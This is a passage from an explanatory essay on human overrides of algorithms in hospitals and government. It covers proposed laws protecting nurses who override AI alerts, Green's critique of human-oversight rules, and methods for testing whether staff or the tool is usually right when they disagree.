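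AB 1979 would help a nurse whose hospital did not let her reject an alert. It is less clear that it would have helped Melissa Beebe, whose hospital already said she could reject one. She feared what would happen if she was wrong, which is the problem AB 2575 was meant to address.

There is also a federal bill, the *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. According to LegisTrack, it would protect health professionals from adverse employment action when they override AI and require employers to adopt policies that allow timely overrides. LegisTrack lists the bill as still in committee, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

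### Do oversight rules move blame to the wrong people?

An agency can buy an inaccurate tool, tell its staff they are free to override it, and then blame them when they don't. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that rules requiring human oversight make this easier. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. The EU's data protection law, for example, restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing", and Canada requires a human to make the final decision when a federal agency uses high-risk AI.

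Green reviews the research on how people work with algorithms and concludes that they cannot reliably do what these rules require, such as catching the algorithm's mistakes. He then argues that the rules make a faulty system look safe enough to adopt. Vendors and agency leaders can point to the human in charge, who usually had no say in buying the system and may have little time to question it.

He proposes that an agency first justify the algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works and that the algorithm improves human decisions. The public would have to review and approve that justification before the agency could use the algorithm. He does not want governments to drop human oversight or ban algorithms.

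One reply to Green is that people can sometimes oversee a system well. Allegheny County's call screeners noticed many scores that were too low, and participants in the hiring experiment did better than people or the algorithm alone when the algorithm's advice suited what they knew. These findings weaken the first step of Green's argument but not his proposal, since an agency with such evidence could present it. The hiring task was also much simpler than a government decision, and participants knew exactly what information the algorithm lacked.

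Another reply is that approval before adoption cannot catch every problem. US immigration officers had used their software for years before it stopped recommending release. A review of the original version would not have covered that change, so agencies would need to review the software again after each major change. Even a well-chosen system will make mistakes in individual cases, and somebody has to be able to stop them.

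Legislators could also address blame directly. AB 2575 would have stopped companies that developed, selected or deployed a clinical system from arguing that they were not liable because a worker had failed to override it. The worker, the vendor and the hospital could all still have been at fault. Newsom's veto message did not discuss this clause, according to Nonalgorithmic. The Osorio ruling let a case go ahead against the detective who had allegedly relied on the match, which shows that a frontline decision-maker can be the first to face a legal claim.

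### What if staff are usually wrong?

Making overrides easier raises the error rate if most of the additional overrides are wrong. They probably would be for the roughly 90% of bail judges who did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. An organisation should find out whether staff or the tool is usually right when they disagree before it chooses a remedy.

Past overrides can be a misleading guide to whether making overrides easier would help, because staff who find overriding difficult or risky may do it only when they feel surest. Even if most of those overrides were correct, most of the additional ones could be wrong.

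The organisation also needs to know about disagreements that staff keep to themselves. In a random sample of cases, it could ask staff to record their own decision before they see the system's. Reviewers could then judge which decision was right without knowing which one came from the system. If staff were right in 110 of 200 disagreements, the true share could be from about 48% to 62%, so a small organisation might need a year or more of cases to get a clear answer. The organisation should also count each kind of mistake separately.

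Recording a judgement before seeing the AI's result may make it safer for staff to disagree with it. Mock jurors were less likely to side against a radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result. But recording a judgement first takes time, and people may cling to an answer once they have written it down.

A hospital could test the remedy more directly by dropping the approval rule for overrides on a random half of its wards and comparing the error rates. To see where any difference came from, it could use McLaughlin and Spiess's calculation, which separates the result if everyone had followed the system from what people added or lost by departing from it. In their hiring experiment, no algorithm alone could get more than 76% of decisions right. With the most successful advice, participants got 81.6% right, so their departures must have added at least 5.6 percentage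 points. With ordinary advice, their departures added almost nothing.

If staff are right in most disputes, the hospital has good reason to drop the approval rule everywhere. It should keep the rule if they are mostly wrong, or find out why they distrust a system that outperforms them. Staff may be right only about a recognisable group, such as leukemia patients, whose condition the sepsis algorithm doesn't account for. The hospital could then stop sending alerts for that group, or let nurses dismiss them without approval, and keep the rule for everyone else. It would have to recheck the exception whenever the vendor updated the algorithm, because a new version might account for leukemia, and nurses would then no longer have that reason to override it.
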